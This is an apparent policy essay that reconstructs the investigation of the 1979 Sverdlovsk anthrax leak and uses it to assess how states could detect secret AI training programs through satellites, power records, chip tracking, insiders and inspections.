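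He still considered the process a significant achievement. It confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites the teams visited, and it led to the destruction of some equipment at Obolensk. Berdsk and Omutninsk changed some of their work, though perhaps because they needed money. But the inspectors never saw many of Biopreparat's other facilities, and many directors who had led the secret work kept their jobs.

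### The visit to Stepnogorsk

The trilateral talks also produced no agreement on access to sites in other former Soviet republics. The United States avoided this problem in 1995 by dealing directly with Kazakhstan, whose government let a team of American scientists and officials into the Stepnogorsk plant. Wampler and Blanton write that the United States learned the full extent of the operation only then.

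Kazakhstan's leaders had little to lose by letting them in. They had not founded the program or lied about it to foreign governments, and no Kazakh general had built a career on it that he needed to protect. They also had a large contaminated site, and the American government might help clean it up if it knew about it.

Photographs from inside the factory are now public, and one illustrates Hoffman's account. But the British and American governments were still keeping their reports on the Russian visits secret when Kelly wrote about them in 2002.

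Stepnogorsk is an encouraging example, but investigators cannot plan on similar circumstances. The Americans got in because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the plant happened to be outside Russia. They also arrived after the program there had ended, so the visit did more to improve the historical record than to protect anyone from an active threat.

### Russia's position since then

The defence ministry never accepted Yeltsin's version of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In the 1998 interview quoted by Wampler and Blanton, General Yevstigneyev said that professionals "simply laugh" at the newspaper stories. He claimed that he had used a computer model to compare an accident at the institute, a natural epidemic and sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute, and that sabotage had scored highest. He also suggested that a brick factory had spread the spores by burning infected cattle.

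Yevstigneyev was asked about a film in which a worker described making biological munitions at the base. He conceded that a workshop had built copies of American bombs. He said the army needed them to learn how to defend itself, which was much the same as the old closed legend.

Despite Yeltsin's admission, later Russian governments have gone back to blaming contaminated food. His decree on pensions also seems to have had little effect. Wampler and Blanton reported in 2001 that the survivors had apparently never received the increases he promised.

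The United States has hardened its accusation. In August 2020 the Commerce Department restricted exports to three Russian military biological institutes, which it linked to a weapons program, and in March 2021 the United States imposed further sanctions on them. In its annual compliance report that year, the State Department stated that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program in violation of the treaty, and it has repeated the charge in later editions. Russia denies the charge, and the published reports include little of the evidence for it.

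The three institutes are in Kirov, Yekaterinburg and Sergiev Posad, which was called Zagorsk when Baker and Shevardnadze drove there in 1990. All three belonged to the military half of the Soviet program, whose sites the British and American inspectors never managed to visit.

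## Establishing the cause on the ground

Matthew Meselson's team arrived in the city in June 1992, worked there for 14 days and returned in August 1993. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed the interviews. Olga Yampolskaya had treated victims in intensive care in 1979 and was one of the four physicians who discussed the outbreak with Meselson in Moscow in 1986. The team had letters of introduction from one of Yeltsin's advisers, but no power to search Compound 19 or make anyone hand over documents.

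### What the autopsies showed

An autopsy can show whether a victim inhaled or swallowed anthrax. Lymph nodes filter the fluid that drains from nearby tissue, so the nodes closest to where the infection began are usually the most damaged.

Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993), in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979*, applied this test to the tissue that the two Russian pathologists had kept since the outbreak. Yampolskaya and the American pathologist David Walker re-examined the tissue with them. According to Meselson, who summarised the findings in April 1993, all 42 bodies had bleeding lymph nodes in the chest, but only nine had them in the abdomen.

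Thirty-nine of the 42 also had bleeding lesions in the stomach or intestines, but the pathologists concluded that bacteria had reached the gut through the bloodstream, late in the illness. If the infection had begun in the gut, one would expect the nodes that drain it to be bleeding too, and in most of the bodies they were not. Spread through the bloodstream would also explain why half the victims had bleeding around the brain. Vladimir Nikiforov had shown his American audiences photographs of similar gut lesions in 1988. The photographs were genuine and seemed to support the contaminated-meat story, but lesions in the gut were the wrong evidence for deciding how the victims had caught the disease.

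The main weakness of this argument is that, as the pathologists acknowledged, nobody had published a study of bodies from a confirmed outbreak of intestinal anthrax that they could compare their cases with. They had to reason from how the disease spreads through the body, although a count of 42 affected chests to nine affected abdomens leaves little doubt.

In a letter of 1 September 1992, the two Russians, Abramova and Grinberg, corrected several counts in the draft and asked Meselson to replace "many persons" with "64 persons", a change they called very important. The published abstract still has "many persons". They also wanted to delete a paragraph about the official account's 17 skin cases. Their reason, that they had found no skin cases at autopsy, was a poor one because all 17 patients had reportedly survived.

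The autopsies ruled out infected meat as the cause of these 42 deaths, but they did not show where the spores had come from.

### Rebuilding the list of patients

The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so Meselson and colleagues had to find the patients in other ways. They started with a government list of 68 people who had died, with their birth years and home addresses. Officials had compiled it from KGB records to compensate the families. Larisa Mishustina, the member of parliament who had written to Yeltsin about the leak, gave the team the list.

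A list that came from the KGB needed checking. The team compared it with several other sources:

| Source | What it contained | Match with the compensation list |
|---|---|---|
| Cemetery sector for anthrax victims | 66 grave markers | 61 matched; the other five had no legible name |
| Pathologists' notes | 42 autopsies | 41 matched; one man was unidentified |
| Hospital lists | About 110 people screened for anthrax, 48 of whom died | 46 of the 48 matched |
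| Household interviews | Relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives | All 43 were on the list |
| Clinical case histories | Five survivors who were in hospital in May 1979 | None, because the list covered only deaths |

These overlaps give a rough idea of how many deaths the list missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked. If the list contained 41 of the 42 people in the autopsy notes, it probably contained about 98 percent of all the victims, which implies a total of about 70 rather than the 68 listed.

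The estimate assumes the sources are independent. If the army had secretly buried someone elsewhere, that person would be missing from every source. The team could check this for Compound 32, where residents said the list included all their dead. It interviewed no one in Compound 19, although five people on the list had lived there.

The team removed three people from the list because re-examination of their tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. It then added the unidentified man from the autopsy notes, bringing the number of deaths to 66. The team also found 11 survivors, for a total of 77 patients.

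The list of survivors is much less complete. Soviet physicians had reported 32 in 1988, and some people with mild illness may never have gone to hospital. *The sepsis model*, a review of how inhaled anthrax kills, cites an analysis that estimated about 250 cases and 100 deaths. The number of cases could be right, but 100 deaths is hard to reconcile with the graves and the autopsy notes.

The team used the interviews mainly to establish where each patient had worked and been before falling ill. This was a sensible choice after 13 years. Most of the death certificates that families showed the team gave the cause as sepsis, an overwhelming infection of the blood, which does not indicate how the infection began. Many local people already blamed the base, which could have affected their memories of the illness, but they were less likely to be wrong about where a husband or mother had worked.

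### Where people were during the day

The team could establish both a home and a workplace for 66 of the 77 patients. Most had lived or worked in the south of the city, but nine had done neither. If the spores had come from Compound 19, the team had to explain how these nine people were exposed.

According to their families, five of the victims had been attending classes for military reservists at Compound 32, next to Compound 19. One family had diary notes showing that the course started on Monday 2 April at 8.30 in the morning and that the men went home each evening. If they caught anthrax at or near the base, it must have been during the day in the week of 2 April.

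The team therefore mapped where all 66 people had probably been during the day that week. It placed most workers at their workplaces and reservists at the base, and assumed that pensioners, night workers, unemployed people and anyone on holiday had been at home.

On this map, 57 of the 66 patients were in a narrow zone about 4 km long. It ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, across Compound 32, the ceramics factory and a neighbourhood of small houses. A map of homes would have been much less clear, because only about 40 of the patients lived in the zone, according to the team's case table.

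Three of the remaining nine lived in the zone but worked outside it, and the team moved them to their homes on the final map, which raised the count inside the zone to 60. This looks a little like fitting people to the pattern, so 57 is the safer figure. Of the other six, a truck driver, a pipelayer and a telephone worker had jobs that could have taken them into the zone. A fourth had a temporary job in the district, a fifth was on holiday, and the team had too little information about the sixth.

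The daytime map also explains why no household had more than one case, which had puzzled American officials in 1988. Family members are usually in different places during the day, and most people in the zone did not fall ill. Of the ceramics factory's approximately 1,500 daytime workers, 18 became patients, or just over 1 percent. Ten of the 18 worked in one large building where about 450 people made pipes. At these rates, two cases in the same home would have been unusual.

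The ages of the patients are harder to explain. None was under 24, although there were schools in the zone. The team suggested that few young people had been in the path of the cloud, or that older people are more susceptible. It noted that epidemics of inhalation anthrax in Russian villages early in the 20th century had also spared the young. About 60 percent of the men whose smoking habits the team could establish were moderate or heavy smokers. The team did not compare them with healthy neighbours, so this does not show that smoking increased the risk.

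### The wind and the animals

A line through the human cases points south-southeast from Compound 19. A cloud could have followed that line only when the wind was blowing from the north-northwest. The team obtained the city airport's three-hourly wind reports from an archive in Colorado, where Soviet officials could not confiscate them as they could the hospital files in Sverdlovsk.

If the reservists caught anthrax at the base, the release happened no earlier than 2 April. It happened no later than 4 April, when the first known patient fell ill. Within that period, the wind blew along the line only on Monday 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the wind reports showed it blowing that way, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

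Soviet publications and local documents named six villages where livestock had died of anthrax, and all six lay along the same line, extended into the countryside. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 km from the base. Vets treated 298 sheep there, and seven died, about 2 percent of the flock. The team interviewed the owners of six of the seven, who confirmed the official report. Laboratories had also found anthrax in samples from three other villages, and the first of these samples arrived on 6 April.

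Pyotr Burgasov, who had announced the meat story to the city's doctors in 1979, gave the team some of the livestock records. He may have thought the records supported him, since they proved that animals had died of anthrax. But the dates and places fit a cloud of anthrax spores better than contaminated feed. Nobody has explained why infected bone meal would have reached only villages directly downwind of a military laboratory, or why the animals there began dying three days after the wind blew toward them.

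The argument is strong because the villages, the patients and the wind on 2 April all give nearly the same direction, and the information about each came from a different source. The village evidence alone would be weaker, because a highway might explain why the villages lie in a line, as Meselson had once thought.

### How long inhaled spores take to cause illness

If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the time from infection to first symptoms was most often nine or ten days, and the longest was 43 days. The 1994 paper gives 43 days as the maximum for fatal cases, but its case table shows that the patient with that interval survived. The longest interval among those who died was 40 days.

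Meselson and colleagues cited experiments on monkeys to support incubation periods so much longer than the textbooks allowed. Individual animals fell ill anywhere from two to about 90 days after exposure, and smaller doses took longer on average to cause illness. The cases in Sverdlovsk also fit a single exposure, because the number of fatal cases that began each week declined steadily over the outbreak. A series of leaks or a continuing supply of bad meat would probably have caused new peaks.

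The physicist Dean Wilkening later examined why the estimates had differed. *Sverdlovsk revisited* (Wilkening, 2006) tested four mathematical models of inhalation anthrax against the outbreak. He could reject two, but the data were too limited to choose between the others. According to CISAC, the Stanford research centre where he worked, he found that both the short and the long estimates were correct. Monkeys in vaccine tests had received very large doses and fallen ill within one to five days, while people in Sverdlovsk had probably inhaled only a few spores each and typically fell ill after about ten days.

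Later work supports this explanation. The model in *Modeling the Incubation Period of Inhalational Anthrax*, based on how the bacteria grow in the body, agrees well with the Sverdlovsk cases and with limited animal data. *Mechanistic within-host mathematical model of inhalational anthrax* uses the dates when 30 of the autopsied victims first felt ill.

These models show that a single release on 2 April could have caused the late cases, something both Meselson and the CIA had thought impossible in 1980. They are not independent evidence for the date of the release. *Mechanistic within-host mathematical model of inhalational anthrax*, for example, assumes the 2 April date and calculates every incubation period from it.

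### The Russian objections

In the most detailed Russian reply, *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve (2001) accused Meselson of falsifying evidence and blamed the outbreak on sabotage. Some of their objections raise fair questions.

They used the same weather records as Meselson's team. Because the wind had changed by 3 April and seldom blew from the north again that month, they argued that it could not have carried anthrax to the people who fell ill in the following weeks. But they confused the day people inhaled the spores with the day symptoms began. The cloud needed a north wind for only part of one day, and the rarity of that wind during the rest of the month strengthens the case for 2 April.

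Petrov and colleagues also claimed that an outbreak from a single release should have ended by 10 or 12 April. They accused Meselson of taking his 43-day incubation period from monkeys in an American wool mill, which had breathed contaminated air continuously for weeks. That would be a poor basis for an incubation period, because nobody could know when a monkey had inhaled the spores that killed it. But the figure came from a patient in Sverdlovsk who fell ill on 15 May, and Meselson's team cited other animal experiments as support.

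They had a better point about the end of the outbreak. Citing a 1995 dissertation by Lev Grinberg, they dated the last death to 12 June, nearly a month later than the last one in Meselson's table, although the key to one of their diagrams says 12 July. If the June date is right, the table is missing at least one victim, and the longest incubation period was probably more than 60 days, which would still be within the range seen in monkeys.

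Their other geographical objection was that more victims were far from Compound 19 than close to it. Meselson's team had already answered a similar criticism in 1994. A cloud spreads sideways as it travels, so it reaches more people even though each inhales less. The ceramics factory, which had a large workforce, lay in the cloud's path. The team also did not know exactly where people had been inside the two military compounds, so it could not map the cases closest to the source very precisely.

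An average dose of less than one spore per sheep in Abramovo means that many sheep inhaled no spores and some inhaled one or more, which is consistent with an outbreak that killed about 2 percent of them. Meselson's team also thought that sheep were probably more susceptible than people. Petrov and colleagues ridiculed the figure, remarking that "a spore is not a brick", but they treated it as the dose each sheep received.

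They also quoted a former employee of Compound 19, who said that nobody had disinfected the base, imposed a strict quarantine or handed out tablets. They thought this showed there had been no leak, but the commanders may have failed to protect their own people or not wanted to alarm them. Five residents died of anthrax, so it certainly reached the compound.

Their own theory was that saboteurs had moved spraying devices around the streets and bus stops of southern Sverdlovsk at night, when most of the people outside were men. This theory cannot explain the five reservists, who were near the base only during the day. It also does not explain why the victims and dead animals lined up with the wind on 2 April.

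Petrov and colleagues cited a city health official's claim that the Voice of America, the US government's foreign radio station, had announced the leak on 5 April 1979 as evidence that the Americans had known in advance. They gave the source as the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* of 20 November 1979, but probably meant 20 November 1991, when the paper published an article on the outbreak. If so, the official was remembering a broadcast from 12 years earlier. American intelligence reports from October 1979 show that analysts were still unsure whether there had been a weapons accident.

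Nobody has produced any evidence of sabotage, but the study cannot rule it out. A saboteur could have produced the same map by releasing spores just outside the fence on the morning of 2 April, and the study's method was not precise enough to identify a particular building. If Soviet officials had believed there was an attack, they would have had good reason to accuse a foreign enemy, but they attributed the outbreak to contaminated Soviet meat.

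### One strain or several

Petrov and colleagues also argued that the bacteria were foreign. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, had found genetic markers in the victims' tissue that they associated with anthrax from North America and South Africa. Different samples seemed to contain different strains. Some Americans concluded instead that the Soviets had mixed strains to defeat a vaccine.

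Better genetic tests weakened both theories. In *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008) used small, stable differences in the bacterium's DNA to place the main strain in a large group found mostly in Europe and Asia. The North American strains share an ancestor with this group, probably because European settlers brought anthrax with them. This shared ancestry explains the earlier resemblance.

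Okinaka and colleagues also found a rare mutation in the Sverdlovsk strain. Only three of more than 200 other samples had it, and those came from Norway, Hungary and Slovakia. They then looked for it in tissue from the other victims. Seven of the 12 remaining samples contained enough DNA to test, and all seven had the mutation. One dominant strain therefore seems to have caused most of the infections.

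The bacterium's genome contradicts the local doctors' theory that it was engineered. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced it from the tissue of two victims and found no added genes, no traces of common genetic engineering tools and none of the mutations known to make anthrax resistant to antibiotics. Only about 1 percent of the DNA they read came from the bacterium, and most of the rest was human.

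The two specimens showed no sign of mixed strains, but some of the other victims' tissue contained too little DNA for the same analysis. Sahl and colleagues therefore did not rule out that more than one strain escaped.

A weapons laboratory can use a strain found in nature, so a natural-looking genome is not evidence of a natural outbreak. The closest known relatives of the Sverdlovsk strain were two laboratory vaccine strains, one of them Russian. Sahl and colleagues suggested that all three might descend from the same laboratory stock. This is weak evidence for a laboratory source, and the map of cases and the wind direction are much stronger evidence.

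Some later writers have claimed more than the genetics can support. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the 2026 review of laboratory accidents, states that genetic studies dated the release to 3 or 4 April and that investigators traced more than four strains to the weapons facility. But Sahl and colleagues found that anthrax does not mutate steadily enough to date even the branches of its family tree, so genetic studies could hardly have dated the release to a particular day. And nobody has published a sample from Compound 19 to compare with the victims' bacteria.

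### Milligrams or kilograms

The team's estimate was a few milligrams to nearly a gram, while American estimates ran as high as 10 kilograms, at least 10,000 times more.

All these figures are reconstructions. Investigators start from the number of people who fell ill, estimate how much each of them inhaled, and work back to the source. The hardest step is estimating the dose that kills a small share of the people who inhale it, about 2 percent in the pipe-making building. No experiment has measured this dose in humans, so investigators have to extrapolate from monkeys.

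The 1994 paper gives a range because it does this in two ways. The lower figure comes from assuming that people differ greatly in how easily they become infected, so a very small dose can kill the most vulnerable. The higher figure comes from assuming that everyone is equally susceptible and using a different set of monkey experiments, in which the animals survived larger doses. A larger dose is then needed to kill even 2 percent, which makes the estimated release about 150 times larger.

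American analysts started from a death toll several times too high, which by itself implied a larger release. Assuming that every victim inhaled enough to kill an average person also implies a larger release, but the victims may have been the few people who were unusually easy to infect.

Wilkening's explanation of the incubation periods favours the smaller estimates. If larger doses cause illness sooner, a release of several kilograms should have made many people ill within the first few days, and made far more than 1 or 2 percent of the factory's workers ill. The evidence is not conclusive, because he too had to estimate the doses in Sverdlovsk. The 1994 figure covers only airborne spores, so more material may have left the building and settled close by.

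The amount released matters because American officials had treated a large release as proof of a treaty violation. A laboratory testing vaccines may expose animals to small amounts of airborne anthrax, and a gram or less could escape during this work. It is very hard to think of a peaceful reason for having kilograms of spores that could escape into the air.

If the release was small, that argument fails, but the site may still have been making weapons, because the building could have held more anthrax than leaked.

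### What the laboratory was doing

The study established that the spores came from Compound 19, but ended by saying that "it remains to be learned" what activities were under way there and what caused the release. The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab* reported this limit accurately when the study came out, writing that the findings raised "the possibility" of experiments that violated the treaty.

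The patient list, the map and the wind records are all consistent with the Russian military's claim that the laboratory was working on a vaccine. The evidence that Compound 19 made weapons comes from other sources, mainly former insiders and the Russian government's 1992 admission that the Soviet program had been offensive.

Investigators would have needed the laboratory's records and staff to find out what had happened inside. Meselson proposed in 1993 that Russian military biologists and Western scientists study the outbreak together. Anatoly Kuntsevich, who headed the committee Yeltsin created to oversee biological and chemical disarmament, doubted in September 1992 that the infection had come from the base, and announced that his committee would do its own investigation. The committee's results had still not appeared when *Science* published the team's study in November 1994.

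## What signs a secret AI program would give

Someone looking for a secret AI program could, like Meselson's team, find a suspicious building but have no way to tell whether the work inside is forbidden.

### What an AI treaty would forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention restricts work according to its purpose, which outsiders can seldom see. Many proposed AI agreements would instead limit the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

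*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four would ban training runs outright above a set number of operations, but their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Even people who want an agreement are therefore far apart on what it should ban.

It is still easier to check whether a training run exceeded a numerical limit than to check its purpose. An inspector with reliable records of what the chips did could show that a run had gone over the limit without proving what the model was for. But those records exist only inside the data center. From outside, a data center looks the same whether it is used to train a forbidden model, forecast the weather or answer customers' questions.

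The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which have both civilian and military uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large clusters of AI chips somewhere between the two, because they are big industrial installations that mostly do permitted work.

Limits on computation also go out of date. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from fewer operations. Some models also gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to write thresholds that will last.

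If an AI agreement exempted classified military computing, a government could explain away any guarded data center as military work, just as the Soviets used Biopreparat's "closed legend" to pass off weapons work as defensive research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for methods that would work even if a treaty covered very sensitive uses of AI.

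### Buildings, cooling and electricity

The largest AI data centers are much easier to recognise from above than Soviet weapons plants were. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields.

The best clue visible from above is the cooling equipment, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an observer could see at facilities of three sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

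| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar units on 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

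A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, and the smallest site in the table fits inside a 12-metre container. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would stand out.

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested this with software that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 chips rests mainly on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they may also be looking for data centers that someone has tried to hide.

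A secret program could go to the extreme of putting its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site equivalent to 100,000 H100s is technically feasible but very demanding. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. An ordinary industrial building would be a simpler disguise, since the equipment could arrive in normal shipments and nobody would wonder about the staff. The pesticide plant at Omutninsk gave Biopreparat similar cover.

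Secrecy about a building site is a weak sign of a secret AI program, because guarded data centers with unnamed owners are becoming as ordinary as fenced factories were in Omutninsk. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reports that technology companies routinely use secrecy agreements with local governments so that residents don't know who is building near them.

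Electricity records could help reveal a hidden data center, because data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have flat demand, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts. A foreign investigator would also need the local power company's records, and a cheating government could withhold or falsify them. A hidden site running on its own generators would not appear in them.

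### Following the chips

Foreign purchases did not reveal Biopreparat, partly because many companies sold the equipment it needed. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, can be made by very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, three firms supply the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that controlled these firms could track each new chip from the factory to the data center. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) presents computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it.

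Tracking new chips does not find those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

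Even when the owner of the chips is known, their location may not be. The data centers Epoch has identified hold only about 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for the largest sites. A company could buy chips openly and move some of them elsewhere, and the sales records would still look correct.

A secret program might be able to rent computing power instead of owning chips. Lawfare reports that data center landlords rarely advertise who rents their space. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of customers who train AI models on their servers, but the government then lost interest. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch admits that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much they use it.

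The supply of chips may also become less concentrated. According to Reuters' *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, former ASML engineers at a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype of an advanced chip-printing machine in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor. A prototype is a long way from mass production, but the project shows that a state can keep a large hardware effort out of the news for some time. Western intelligence agencies may have known about it before it was reported.

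### Signals and missing papers

Intercepted signals from Sverdlovsk helped American agencies only in hindsight. Interception could work better against an AI program, because its staff store their work on computers that a spy might break into. A stolen document stating the purpose of a training run would be more useful than many satellite photographs.

A careful operator can suppress a site's signals, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the smallest site that signals intelligence could find. A data center with no outside network connection, for example, would leave little to intercept. Only two of the eight proposals they compare include signals intelligence, perhaps because governments seldom discuss it in public.

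Researchers who stop publishing are another possible sign, but a weak one, as the gaps in Soviet journals were. An AI researcher who stops publishing may have joined a company that keeps its methods secret.

It would be more informative if a group of researchers stopped publishing than if one did. If 40 specialists in training large models stopped publishing within a few months and moved to a city with no known AI company, an analyst would have good reason to look at building permits and chip deliveries there. Two of the eight proposals would monitor where AI researchers work. Such monitoring could catch a program that recruits well-known scientists, but a government could instead choose recent graduates, as the Soviet army did when it recruited Alibek from medical school.

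### People on the inside

Biopreparat ran for 15 years before Pasechnik defected, and an AI program would probably have fewer people who might talk. If they defected at the rate estimated earlier for Biopreparat's pathogen specialists, a program with 500 informed staff would have about a 4 percent chance of a defection in two years.

That figure is very rough, and AI specialists today have more opportunities to travel and change jobs than Soviet scientists had. A state could take those opportunities away. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the authorities at Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first atomic bomb, separated the working groups, housed the families and monitored all communication with the outside world.

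Electricians, lorry drivers and chip installers would also know that the building existed. They could report an unusual site but probably couldn't say what its computers were used for.

Insiders and inspectors can help each other. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in Iran, and the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then found that Iran had broken its obligations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and four other agreements, including the biological treaty.

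### What inspectors would need to examine

The 1991 inspectors found suspicious equipment but no proof, partly because Soviet officials had months to prepare. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows much less warning. According to Wasil and colleagues, its members can demand an inspection of a suspicious site, which the host cannot refuse and which may start within 12 hours of notification.

Speed would be less useful in a data center, where a visitor would see rows of computers and could learn very little by looking at them. Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips had been calculating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways to get it:

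- security features inside the chips that record their activity
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

The sensors would show how much a data center was used, rather like a meter on a fermenter. The company would declare what it had trained, and inspectors would rerun part of that work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. They would then check whether all the declared work accounts for the amount of computation estimated from the power readings. If the data center used enough electricity for three training runs and the company declared two, the company would have to explain the difference.

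Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They think each of the six methods could eventually verify compliance by itself, but cheaters could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve several hard problems. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, but how well these methods work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. The paper is a working draft that has not been formally peer reviewed.

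Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under assumptions that make verification harder. They assume that developers can spread a training run over many small data centers with little loss, that better algorithms quickly reduce the computation needed, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computation today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing monitoring hardware and building a data center that both sides have checked.

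Five years is a long time in AI, and the estimate only starts from when governments begin a serious effort. The earlier paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) recommends exercises in which people play the role of cheats and try to defeat the inspectors. Such exercises might show whether five years is realistic.

Most of this technology would monitor data centers that governments already know about, where inspectors can cut off the power as a crude last resort. A serious cheat would want an undeclared site, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that such sites get less attention in the eight proposals.

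*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those for the later missile treaties. But the IAEA's earlier inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even the record of the strongest systems includes only the violations that somebody found. A similar review of the biological treaty before 1989 would have missed most of the Soviet program.

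### Accidents

A training run has no obvious equivalent of the Sverdlovsk leak. If it fails, the developers may lose time and money, but nobody nearby falls ill. A model might draw attention by acting on computers outside its data center, but only if it is connected to them. Keeping the systems offline would therefore make both accidents and discovery less likely.

### How little time there might be

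The Soviet program lasted for decades, which gave investigators time to recover from their mistakes. A forbidden training run could be over much sooner. The table gives rough estimates of how long one would take under three of the limits in the proposals. The estimates assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, and that large clusters are as efficient as small ones.

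| Limit in operations | With 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A limit of 10^27 operations would be fairly easy to enforce, because exceeding it within a year takes around 80,000 chips, and a site that size is difficult to hide. A limit of 10^24 operations could be broken in a month with 1,000 chips, whose cooling equipment would look normal on a hotel. The stricter limit would cover the most dangerous work, but satellites would be of little help in enforcing it.

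Closing the data center afterwards might achieve little, because a trained model is a set of files that someone with access can copy out of the building. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists several routes that thieves could use, including the main network and covert channels. A government copying its own model would not need to break in. Daley points out that a system that detects a training run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

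Telltale buildings remained at old weapons plants such as Pokrov, but a government could delete an AI model in an afternoon and use the same chips for something lawful the next day. If it kept the model and used it widely, it would still need many chips, so investigators might get a second chance to find it.

### How likely is detection?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centers and sales records would lead to others. The group calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 percent.

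The 98.5 percent is a share of the chips, not the chance of catching a cheat. The remaining 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would be about 300,000 chips. By the rough calculation above, a third of these could break even the loosest limit in ten months. The estimate of more than a decade is for overtaking a rival that still has nearly all the world's chips, which is much harder than breaking the agreement.

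The group's confidence also depends on the two governments opening their records to each other. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They think a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it. But they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although those near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

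Researchers using only public information find much less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems and estimates that they make up 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. Most owners of the missing systems had probably just published too little about them, rather than tried to hide them. An intelligence agency would find more, but we can't tell from these sources how much more.

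### Five methods and one cover story

Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong together. If satellites, electricity records, chip sales, intercepted signals and insiders each have a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret program in a year, and these chances are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. The chance that at least one exposes it is therefore 67 percent.

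A good cover story makes the methods less independent. Suppose the program is disguised as a cloud computing company. That would explain the building, the electricity use and the chip purchases, so the three methods based on these signs would succeed or fail together and count as one. The chance of detection would fall to 1 − 0.8^3, or 49 percent. If all five methods depended on the same story, it would be 20 percent.

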